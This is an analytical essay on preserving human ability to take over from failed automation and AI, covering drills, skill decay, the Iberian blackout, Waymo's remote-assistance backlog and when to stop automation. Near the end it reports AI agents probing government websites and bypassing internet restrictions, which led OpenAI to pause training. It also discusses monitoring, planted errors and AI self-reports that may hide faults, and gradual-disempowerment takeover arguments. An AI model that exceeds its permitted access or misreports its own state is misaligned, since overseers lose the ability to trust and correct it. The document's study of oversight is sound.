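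A week later, three-quarters of the students had a refresher of about half an hour, and the rest had none. One group started the plant four times with the manual beside them. Another group had a single attempt from memory, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them. Instead of using the plant, the third group did computer exercises, such as putting the steps in order and finding mistakes in a written procedure. After another week, all the students tried to start the plant without help.

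In the first of the three experiments, the steps of the procedure were always the same. In the second, the last few steps depended on the temperatures in the plant. In the third, students had to carry out two procedures at once. The table shows how many litres of purified gas each group produced on average at its first attempt, so higher numbers are better.

| Refresher | Fixed steps | Steps that depended on the plant | Two procedures at once |
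|---|---|---|---|
| Four starts with the manual | 207 | 106 | 294 |
| One start from memory | 135 | 160 | 159 |
| Exercises without the plant | 113 | 1 | 157 |
| None | 83 | 19 | 44 |

Taken together, the refreshers clearly raised output in the first and third experiments, but not by a statistically significant margin in the second. The group that practised four times had the highest output in two of the three experiments, although its lead over the group with one attempt was statistically significant only in the third. In the second experiment, the group with one attempt produced more gas on average but made 60% of the possible mistakes, compared with 35% for the group that practised four times.

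In the third experiment, the output of students without a refresher fell from 490 litres in training to 44 two weeks later. This comparison exaggerates the loss of skill, because Frank and Kluge used each student's best attempt in training but only the first attempt at the end. But the group that practised four times still produced 294 of its original 435 litres by the same measure.

The third group's exercises, which resemble a tabletop exercise, worked about as well as one real attempt when students had to run two procedures at once. But when students had to read the plant to decide what to do next, the same kind of exercise left them with almost no output. *Counteracting skill decay* (Kluge and Frank, 2014) found a similar split in two earlier experiments with 68 people each. People who refreshed their memory by starting the plant kept the skill. Those who rehearsed the procedure mentally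 or took a written test kept their knowledge of it, but their skill declined moderately. A crew that has only talked about manual operation may therefore explain it well but fail to do it.

The practice group started the plant four times with the manual, while the testing group started it only once, from memory, so the experiments can't show whether one attempt from memory teaches more than one attempt with the manual. This doesn't matter much to a manager who has half an hour for training, since four guided attempts appear to be the safer choice.

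Real emergencies are also more stressful than a student experiment. In *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019) found that stress made people worse at monitoring the simulated plant but did not reduce how much they produced with it. An operator being watched by a mayor might start the pump correctly but fail to notice the tank filling up.

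### From students to staff

*Counteracting skill decay* describes refreshers as "not costly and easy to implement", which is fair for half an hour at a screen. But plant managers need to know whether half an hour would maintain an experienced operator's skills for three months or a year. The experiments don't show this, because the researchers tested novices over two weeks.

A later paper, *What should I do now?*, describes two field studies of short refreshers in the chemical industry, which, unlike aviation and shipping, has no established standard for refresher training. In one, 24 trainee chemical technicians practised emergencies in virtual reality. In the other, 45 people played a game at work over three sessions to improve their teamwork. Both refreshers showed potential to counteract skill loss, but because the first study tested only trainees, it provides little evidence about people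 who learned the work ten years ago.

Experience may also affect which kind of refresher people need. According to Ruhr University Bochum, a 2022 review by its researchers found that even small refreshers help, and that less experienced staff gain more from hands-on practice than from mental rehearsal. A plant with only a few hours of simulator time should probably give most of them to recent recruits, though managers may be inclined to send the people who would lead the response.

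### Emergencies that arrive on schedule

People can also learn to perform a drill without learning the skill it is meant to teach. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator on a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded correctly and with little variation between them when these events came just as they did in training, but less appropriately and with wide variation when the events came unexpectedly.

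The pilots had therefore learned responses that depended partly on knowing what was coming. The co-pilots of Air France 447 had practised losing their airspeed readings in the same kind of predictable exercise. An airline that looked only at the scheduled tests would have concluded that all 18 pilots were ready.

How pilots train can affect how well they handle surprise. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman and colleagues (2018) had 20 pilots practise the same control failures in an unfamiliar simulated aircraft. Ten practised in a predictable way, while for the other ten, the failures were varied and hard to predict. The second group took longer to identify the failures during practice, but understood and handled a surprise failure better afterwards. The two groups did about equally well in other tests that checked for differences in basic handling and in how easily they were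 surprised.

Twenty pilots is a small sample, and the experiment doesn't show how long the advantage lasts. The finding is still useful because varying the drills takes little extra effort. An instructor who already has a simulator and a crew for an afternoon can change the fault, the starting conditions and the gauge that gives a false reading. Trainees will probably look worse while they are learning this way, and managers who judge training by how smoothly the sessions go might well stop it.

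### Encouragement and compulsion in US aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has advised US airlines on hand-flying in three non-binding documents. In January 2013 it warned in a safety alert, SAFO 13002, that continuous use of automatic flight systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly, and it encouraged airlines to promote manual flying when conditions were suitable. In a second alert in 2017, SAFO 17007, it recommended that airlines develop training and policies to keep pilots proficient at manual flying. It gave fuller advice in a 2022 advisory circular, AC 120-123.

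Such advice can also lead pilots to practise the wrong thing. In Casner and colleagues' later study, most of the pilots who switched off the autopilot to practise kept the flight director on, which spared them much of the thinking by showing them how to pitch and bank. A pilot who wants to practise navigation has to turn off that display too and keep track of the aircraft's position without the flight computer.

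The FAA went further with stalls and other dangerous situations. Section 121.423 of the federal aviation rules, which airlines had to follow from March 2019, requires pilots to train in a full simulator to recover from a full stall and from extreme attitudes. They must also practise flying slowly by hand, flying departures and arrivals by hand, and coping without reliable airspeed readings. This covers much of what the Air France co-pilots had never practised in realistic conditions. However, pilots know from the rule which events to expect, so an instructor has to find ways to surprise them.

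Between the two alerts, the Transportation Department's inspector general reviewed the FAA's oversight of manual flying and automation monitoring. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016) reported that the FAA was poorly placed to know how often airline pilots flew by hand. The FAA had not ensured that airlines' training focused enough on manual flying, and it had no adequate way to assess whether pilots could monitor the automation. Without data on these skills and how often pilots used them, the FAA could hardly tell whether its first alert had changed anything. Airlines could supply some of the data cheaply, because aircraft already record when the autopilot is on.

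### "A Day without SCADA"

The US Environmental Protection Agency scheduled a national drill for water utilities, a two-hour webinar called "A Day without SCADA", for 8 July 2026, 18 days before the Minnesota attacks began (EPA, 2026). In the drill's scenario, utilities lose their phone lines and internet access, and with them email, cloud services and remote access to SCADA.

In a bulletin, EPA (2026) invited utilities either to practise manual operations at their own plant or to join a tabletop exercise, so they could choose how hard to make their training. It also offered a one-hour session in June on how to test the change from automatic to manual operation. Frank and Kluge's experiments suggest why practising at the plant is very different from a tabletop exercise.

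A tabletop exercise is still worth holding. WaterISAC's *EPA to Conduct 2026 National Cyber Drill Focused on Operating Without Telecommunications* (2026) urged utilities to use the drill to check their manual procedures and find single points of failure, such as having only one person who knows how to start the backup pump. Staff can find many of these through discussion. A town with two public works employees can also spare them for two hours more easily than for a day.

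EPA doesn't appear to have published how many utilities took part in the drill, how many practised on real equipment or how well they performed. There is also no public evidence that any of the utilities attacked later that month took part. So neither the good record in Minnesota nor the outages elsewhere show whether the drill worked.

The attacks also differed from EPA's drill, which cut the connection between a plant and the outside world. The July attackers changed passwords on the controllers to lock operators out and changed the controllers' network addresses to disconnect them, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems*. Staff could get through EPA's drill, like an isolation test, with local controllers still running the pumps, but a plant that has lost its controllers needs people who can do the controllers' work.

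The energy industry's Liberty Eclipse exercise is more realistic. According to the American Public Power Association, it makes participants respond under pressure, as in a real cyberattack, and shows them the results of their choices as they happen. But it mainly tests how well experts defend their systems, and a utility could defend its network well without employing anyone who can run a substation by hand.

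### Rotation and work without AI

Unlike drills, which interrupt the normal job, rotation makes manual work part of it. A company with one old plant and nine automated ones could have its operators take turns working at the old plant. An employer whose staff use AI could have them do the same task with it on some days and without it on others.

Mitchell and colleagues propose this second kind of rotation for people who oversee AI agents. They also want overseers to do the underlying task regularly without AI, partly so that someone in the organisation still understands the work. Their other proposals are compulsory breaks, dividing long or high-stakes oversight among several people, and letting some users decide whether and when to see the AI's answer. They did not test whether any of these measures preserves skill.

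The Polish colonoscopy study gives reason to doubt that rotating between work with and without AI is enough to preserve manual skill. Its doctors were in effect already doing this, and their detection rate without AI still fell, though perhaps for other reasons. If AI did cause the fall, days without it were not enough. The doctors may have needed someone to check how carefully they searched on those days, or a longer period without AI to return to their old habits.

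How an employer spaces out manual work could matter as much as the total hours. Suppose each operator spends a tenth of the year at the old plant. If she does it all in one spell of about five weeks, she then goes 47 weeks without manual work, whereas if she does one shift in every ten, she never goes much more than two weeks without it. Research on skill loss supports the shorter gaps. But a long spell makes her more likely to see an unusual fault through from beginning to end, and a newcomer may need several weeks to learn the work. An employer could reasonably start recruits with a long spell and give everyone else single shifts spread through the year.

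Rotation also works only if the old plant resembles the one that may fail. An operator who is skilled with the valves at a small pumping station may not know where to find the valves at a large treatment works.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an AI agent's work. If an overseer misses one, the employer can give her a break, a different task or retraining. Bainbridge had considered a related idea for industrial plants, making the automation fail more often to keep operators alert, but called it a mistake because they would stop trusting the system.

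Her objection also applies to planted errors. If an AI makes one real mistake in 1,000 outputs and the employer plants one in every 100, overseers see 11 times as many errors as the AI makes. They may start to distrust good advice, or assume that any strange output is another test. The employer can reduce this problem by planting fewer errors and revealing each one immediately. It should also keep planted errors out of live equipment, where a missed one could open a real valve.

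Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance. Staff who fear this have a reason to warn one another about the planted errors, which would make the results worthless.

### What practice costs

Practice itself takes up little of the working time at a large plant. If 30 operators each practise for four hours a quarter, that adds up to 480 hours a year. At 1,800 working hours each, they work 54,000 hours in total, so practice takes about 0.9% of their time, or roughly a quarter of one full-time job.

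If operators train in groups of three and the instructor spends an hour preparing for each hour of teaching, instruction adds 320 hours, for a total of 800. At $60 an hour, that time costs $48,000 a year. A $400,000 simulator that lasts ten years adds $40,000 a year, bringing the total to almost $3,000 a year per operator.

The same simulator would cost a town with two operators $20,000 a year per operator, not counting the time they spend training. Small utilities would do better to share one or use something much simpler. If Bainbridge was right that a primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, an ordinary computer might be enough, with occasional practice on the town's own pump.

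The same 16 hours a year may also work better when split into shorter sessions. Four hours a quarter allows eight half-hour sessions, about one every 11 days. That is close to the weekly spacing in the Bochum experiments, which did not cover the three-month gaps left by one long session each quarter. Short sessions take more organising, but operators can fit them into a quiet part of a shift without travelling to a training centre.

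Practising on live equipment saves the cost of a simulator but can cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. In March 1967 a Delta Air Lines crew crashed a DC-8 near New Orleans while practising an approach with simulated engine failures, killing all six people on board and 13 on the ground. Airlines now practise such emergencies in simulators.

A plant manager can weigh this risk with a rough calculation. Suppose 30 operators each do four live manual starts a year, and one start in 2,000 causes a mishap. Practice would then cause 0.06 mishaps a year. Suppose also that the plant needs a real takeover once in ten years, and that practice raises the chance of success from 60% to 95%. Practice would then prevent 0.035 failed takeovers a year, so it is worthwhile only if a failed takeover does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a practice mishap.

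Live practice probably makes sense for a town's water supply. The crew can practise with a full tower, an instructor beside the pump and the automatic shutdown still active, so a mistake might only leave a wet floor. Where one wrong valve could release a toxic gas, the manager should limit live practice to harmless steps and use a simulator for the rest.

### A drill that a crew could fail

A drill can also measure whether this practice has worked, but only if it resembles a real failure. Crews shouldn't know when it will happen or what will fail. The evidence from the 747 pilots suggests that a crew that passes an announced drill may still respond badly to a surprise. An observer who knows the plan should be ready to stop the drill, and the equipment that protects people from injury should stay on.

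Some drills should start at three in the morning, because a daytime drill won't reveal problems caused by night staffing. A plant may have six people in the building by day and two at night, with its best electrician asleep 40 minutes away. If a tank will overflow in half an hour, she can't get there in time.

A two-hour drill also can't show whether a plant has enough people to keep running by hand. Suppose a plant with 30 operators normally needs three at a time, but eight when it runs by hand. Eight people around the clock work 1,344 hours a week, while 30 operators on 40-hour weeks provide only 1,200. The plant could easily manage the first day and still run out of rested staff within the week. Few utilities can run by hand for a week as a test, but they can do it through at least one night and one change of shift, count how many people the work takes, and calculate how long their staff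 could keep going.

The newest recruits need to do the work themselves during a drill. If a veteran is on shift, the observer can ask him to stand aside and speak only to prevent harm. Otherwise the drill may measure his knowledge, which the plant will lose when he retires. Choosing crews at random also stops a manager from always sending the best one.

Finally, the observer should write down what went wrong and how long each step took, including problems the crew solved. A seized valve, a missing key and ten minutes spent on the wrong diagnosis need different remedies, and recording only that the crew "completed the exercise" leaves out all three. Managers should use the record to fix the plant and plan more practice. If they use it to punish people, somebody will start warning crews before drills.

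A perfect drill record is weaker evidence than it looks. If ten randomly chosen crews all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. Even after 30 passes in a row, it could be almost 10%. A plant that has passed every drill for years should therefore make the next one harder.

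## What if nobody could run the system by hand?

Some manual takeovers would fail no matter how much the crew had practised. The process may move too fast for anyone to follow, or require more decisions a minute than the people on shift can make. Its builders may have left out hand controls. Such systems need a fallback that doesn't rely on a person doing the automation's job.

### An aircraft that no pilot can balance

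In the 1980s NASA and the US Air Force flew the X-29, an experimental jet with forward-swept wings. Its designers deliberately made it unstable, so a small change in the angle of its nose would grow instead of dying out. According to NASA's fact sheet, computers adjusted the control surfaces up to 40 times a second. The pilot chose where to go, but could not keep the aircraft stable without the computers.

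More practice would not have changed this. Suppose a disturbance doubles every 0.15 seconds and a pilot takes half a second to notice it and move the stick. By then, a one-degree error has grown to about ten degrees. A pilot who reacts twice as fast still faces an error of about three degrees, and has to judge the correction perfectly while the error keeps growing.

The X-29's fallback was therefore more automation. The aircraft had three digital computers, each with a simpler analogue backup, and it switched to the backups if two of the digital computers failed. NASA considered the risk of losing the whole system no greater than that of a mechanical failure in an ordinary aircraft's controls.

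### Why Spain's operators ran out of time

A power grid is usually more forgiving, but on 28 April 2025 the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed within about 90 seconds. The official investigation found that the voltage had risen too high, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators.

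Spain's operators lower the voltage partly by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. They connect and disconnect these coils manually. In the half hour before the collapse, power on the grid swung back and forth, and the operators disconnected some reactors when the voltage dipped. The steps they took to calm the swings then pushed the voltage up again.

| Time | What happened |
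|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | The voltage starts rising at many points on the grid |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and the grid loses 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | The grid loses another 727 MW near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | The grid starts losing a further 928 MW across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

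Power plants disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, to protect their equipment. But many of these plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each one that disconnected raised the voltage further and made the next disconnection more likely. At 12:32 the operators had connected about 58% of the reactors' capacity. ENTSO-E reported that manual switching was too slow for them to connect the rest in time.

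"Manual" here covers deciding what to switch as well as switching it. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that operators needed time to decide on each connection and process it. If that took two minutes per reactor, even an operator working twice as fast would have been too late, because the first large loss came 57 seconds after the voltage began to climb.

Skill fade is an unlikely explanation, because operators switched reactors as part of their normal work, and doing so had helped to steady the voltage until 12:32. Manual control was slow, so it could handle gradual changes in the grid but failed when the grid changed quickly.

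The investigators found that the blackout had many interacting causes, so it would still be wrong to say that manual switching caused it. Some power plants did too little to control the voltage, and others disconnected too early. The investigators' simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power control could have prevented the collapse, but this doesn't prove that the unused reactors would have been enough. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, maintained that it had enough power plants connected to control the voltage. A study by EPRI, a US research institute, found that the limited use of automatic switching had slowed the grid's response, but its sponsors, the power producers Iberdrola and Endesa, had an interest in where the blame fell.

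Reports also differ on what the investigators recommended. According to Power Magazine, they wanted grid operators to control shunt reactors automatically. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes a more cautious proposal to analyse the problem in detail and consider a common European approach. Nobody appears to have proposed training operators to switch faster.

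### Robotaxis that stopped to ask

People can also fail to keep up when each decision is easy but too many arrive together. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it should go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

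Waymo's product director Chinmay Jain told a city hearing in March 2026 that the early hours of the December blackout in San Francisco went fairly well. The Voice of San Francisco reported that requests increasingly overloaded the remote staff as the blackout continued into the evening. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it may have been counting stoppages, which can include several by the same car.

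People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout. Waymo eventually suspended its service and had its cars pull over and park.

Remote workers could not have driven the cars away. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported the company as saying that these workers advise the car but do not steer it, and that only a US-based response team could move a stopped vehicle. Most of the remote staff had no hand controls to practise with.

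There were also few of them. Waymo (2026) reported that about 70 were on duty worldwide in February for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. At the hearing, the company declined to give supervisors its ratio of remote operators to vehicles. One worker can easily look after 43 cars if they rarely need help, but not if they all reach dark junctions at the same time.

A small shortage of staff can quickly cause long delays. Suppose cars send 40 requests a minute and the staff can answer 30. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request will take 20 minutes to reach someone. If requests then drop to 20 a minute, the staff need another hour to clear the backlog. Training might help them answer somewhat faster, but a company would have to plan for the spike by hiring more people or reducing how often the cars send requests. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety,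 told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

The cars' connection may also have been a problem. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, and warned that robotaxis could lose contact with the people who help them. Waymo blamed the backlog. Extra staff would shorten a backlog but would not help a car that had lost its connection.

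Waymo's main remedy was to rely less on remote staff. Jain said at the hearing that the company could now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars would not need to contact remote staff at dark traffic lights. This is sensible, since the cars had already crossed thousands of these lights, but it removes a human check. A mistaken message to the fleet could misdirect hundreds of cars, rather than the one car affected by a remote worker's mistake.

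### What to fall back on instead

Simpler automation is the obvious replacement for a person who would be too slow, as with the X-29's analogue computers and the local controllers in the water network around Minot. A simple controller is easier to understand and test than the system it replaces, but it protects only against the failures its designers anticipated. Spain and Portugal both had automatic schemes that disconnect customers to save the grid, and Power Magazine reports that these worked as designed on the day of the blackout. But their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation, and the schemes could not stop a collapse that began with high voltage.

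If the process has a safe state, the automation can stop there, but whether that state is safe depends on what is happening around the machine. A robotaxi stopped at a junction is unlikely to hit anyone, but it may block an ambulance. The number of machines that stop together also matters. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to release them in a particular order. That is difficult if the company's system treats every car separately.

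Reserves give people time. Braham had its water tower, and a hospital can have a generator and a tank of fuel. But a reserve runs out, and it may be smaller than its owner thinks. Suppose a telephone exchange buys a battery that lasts eight hours. If after some years the battery holds 70% of its original charge and the equipment uses 40% more power, the battery lasts only four hours. During the Iberian blackout, voice communications failed at local grid companies and power plants, which slowed the recovery. The investigators recommended that grid operators and important power plants be able to communicate by voice for at least 24 hours without relying on public networks.

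A utility can also fall back on a minimum service level. It might promise to supply hospitals and keep water pressure in the mains, while everyone else goes without hot showers or air conditioning. Staff can sustain this by hand for longer than full service, provided the utility has chosen a level they can maintain and has equipment that can separate the important customers from the rest. Grid operators can't always separate them. Their emergency schemes often disconnect solar panels along with the customers on the same line, and so lose generation they need. Somebody also has to decide in advance who will go without, which is unpopular when the emergency may never come.

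All of these fallbacks need maintenance and testing, just as operators need practice. Suppose a backup controller has a 5% chance each year of developing a fault that nobody can see until they switch it on. After ten years without a test, the controller has a 40% chance of not working. With a full test and any necessary repair every year, the chance is never more than 5%.

A black start means starting a power plant without outside electricity and then building a working network around it. When Spain was restoring its grid, black starts failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalucía, which had to wait for power from neighbouring areas. The investigators called for realistic black-start tests at least every three years and joint training for the companies involved. A utility that replaces its manual fallback with an automatic one therefore still needs people who can maintain the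 automatic system and who know what to do if it fails.

### When should people switch the automation off?

Someone who suspects a fault in the automation has to weigh the danger of leaving it on against the harm of doing without it. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used expected value to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Their calculation includes the likelihood of a failure, how often the person and the machine would miss it or raise a false alarm, and the consequences of right and wrong decisions. A similar calculation can be used to decide whether to switch the automation off.

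Let p be the probability that the operator's suspicion is correct, H the loss that stopping would avert if it is, and C the loss that stopping would cause. Leaving the automation on results in an average avoidable loss of pH, so the operator should stop it when pH is greater than C, or when p is greater than C/H.

This example uses invented numbers to compare two plants with the same automation and the same possible loss. One has a crew that can keep the service going by hand, and the other would have to cut customers off.

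| | Crew can keep the service going | Crew cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that stopping would avert (H) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost of stopping (C) | 20 | 300 |
| Stop when suspicion exceeds | 2% | 30% |
| Best choice at 10% suspicion | Stop, at a cost of 20 | Keep running, at an expected cost of 100 |

At 10% suspicion, the operator in the second plant is right to leave the automation on, even though she knows it may be dangerous. She has a working switch and the authority to use it, but the loss of manual skill has made using it worse, on average, than leaving the automation on. The lost skill adds 80 to her plant's average loss in this incident alone.

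Most real crews are somewhere between these two. Suppose a takeover causes a loss of 20 if it succeeds and 300 if it fails. A crew with a 95% chance of success has an average loss of 34 and should stop the system once its suspicion reaches 3.4%. If the crew's chance of success drops to 60%, the average loss rises to 132 and the crew should wait until its suspicion reaches 13.2%.

A manager who overestimates the crew makes the opposite mistake. He believes that stopping loses only 20, so he switches the system off at 5% suspicion to avoid an expected loss of 50. He then discovers that nobody can run the plant by hand, and loses 300. He would have kept the system running if he had assessed the crew accurately. A nominal override can therefore lead people to stop when they shouldn't.

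The calculation assumes that stopping prevents the whole loss, that C is the same whether or not the suspicion is correct, and that the operator has to decide now. If stopping prevented only half the loss, both thresholds would double, to 4% and 60%. If she can read an independent gauge within a minute and the danger is an hour away, she should read the gauge first. The rule also treats a small chance of a disaster as equivalent to a smaller loss that is sure to happen. If the disaster could kill people, many people would want to stop at a lower probability than the formula gives.

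A low threshold also causes many unnecessary stops. If a good crew stopped the plant 50 times at exactly 2% suspicion, it would be wrong about 49 times. Together, the 50 stops would cost 1,000, the same as the one loss they prevented. A manager who reprimands operators after each false alarm would soon raise their threshold, and the plant would lose much of the benefit of having a crew that can take over.

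### When everyone needs the same experts

A plant may be able to stop at low cost only because it can call for help. Relying on help works badly when a fault or an attack affects many plants at once, as the 2026 attacks on water systems did. Suppose ten utilities use the same AI and all have reason to suspect it. Each can switch to manual at a cost of 20 with a specialist team's help or 300 without it, but the team can help only two of them.

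At 10% suspicion, each utility expects to lose 100 by leaving the AI on.

| Number of utilities that stop | Cost of stopping | Expected loss at the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two | 40 | 800 | 840 |
| All ten | 2,440 | 0 | 2,440 |

The best outcome is for two utilities to stop and eight to carry on. But if every utility's plan assumes that the team will come, all ten will stop, and together they will be much worse off than if none had. They need to agree beforehand who gets help first. If suspicion is above 30%, all ten should stop anyway, because stopping is then better than carrying on, even without help.

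The sum leaves out the loss of help from neighbours, which favours stopping. If all ten fail together, the neighbours who would normally send water or spare parts have none to send, so the loss at each may be more than 1,000.

San Francisco's emergency services faced this kind of competition during the power cut. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, with a wait of 53 minutes on one call. The hotline might have seemed adequate on an ordinary day. A drill of one plant, or one stalled car, can't reveal that the experts have promised to help in several places at once.

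### When the AI reports that all is well

Operators often base their suspicion, the p in the calculation, partly on what the system reports about itself. If an AI system writes its own status reports, whatever has impaired its decisions may also have impaired the reports.

Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI has a dangerous fault, and its report shows nothing wrong. If such reports reveal 90% of faults and never raise a false alarm, the chance of a fault falls to about 1.1%. But if the fault would make the AI report that all is well, the report gives her no information and the chance is still 10%.

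The crew that can stop at a cost of 20 should carry on at 1.1% suspicion and stop at 10%. The crew that needs 30% suspicion before stopping should carry on in both cases. It may fully understand that the report is worthless and still have too much to lose by stopping.

Independent evidence is therefore especially valuable to a crew that can't take over. A mechanical gauge or a laboratory sample could raise the crew's suspicion from 10% to 60%, which would justify even an expensive stop. A second AI isn't truly independent if it learned from the same data or reads the same sensors, because it may make the same mistake.

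### A pause that OpenAI could afford

In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its AI agents probed government websites in unexpected ways. It was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that the pause also covered evaluation of its most capable models and any work in which they used tools.

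No one had to take over the models' work by hand. Stopping a training run for a week makes it a week late but doesn't interrupt an essential service such as a town's water supply. In the calculation, C was low enough for OpenAI to stop before it knew how serious the problem was. The pause on tool use might have been harder on outsiders if they had relied on those models for daily work.

The burden of stopping is low but not zero. OpenAI had already tightened security in its research systems before the September pause, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that this had caused significant costs and delays. In August the company also paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. However, it was able to resume some work by restoring a more limited way for models to run code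 and assessing each job before allowing it to restart, which is close to a minimum service level.

OpenAI also adopted a rule that makes stopping the default. If an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring covers the model's actions as well as its available reasoning, so it does not depend entirely on the model's own account. A power company could hardly adopt the same rule for the AI that balances its grid unless it had another way to keep the power on.

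### How stopping becomes unaffordable

Without ever deciding to, a company or country can become so dependent on AI that stopping it would do too much harm. Suppose a city has ten departments, and stopping its AI would at first do 20 units of harm. Each department then hands its work to the AI and lets its manual fallback lapse, which adds 28 units. After all ten have done so, stopping the AI would do 300 units of harm. If leaving it running could do 1,000 units of harm, the chance of that happening must now exceed 30% to justify a stop, up from 2% at first. Each department raised this threshold by less than three percentage points.

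Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a much larger version of this process in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and cooperate. As AI takes over more of these roles, people could lose their influence step by step, without any AI suddenly seizing power. Competition would drive the process, because a company or state that kept people in these roles would fall behind those that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could become irreversible.

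Their argument is about power more than skill. A population could know how to do all the old work and still have little influence if nobody needed them to do it. But the loss of skill and the loss of influence reinforce each other, since workers who can still run the grid have more bargaining power than those who can't.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in an online comment on the paper that this kind of failure was implausible if developers could make each AI system follow its designers' intentions at little extra cost. He was more worried about people using AI to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated part of his objection, arguing that competition could still push institutions away from human interests even if each system did what its users asked. Neither side can point to a society that has gone through the whole process, and they disagree mostly about how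 far people with obedient AI could resist that competition.

Greenblatt's condition would help with only half of the stopping decision, because AI that reliably follows its designers' intentions has a lower p, the chance that something is wrong with it, but the same C. A cyberattack or a long power cut could still disable a well-behaved AI in a city that has no other way to run its water supply.
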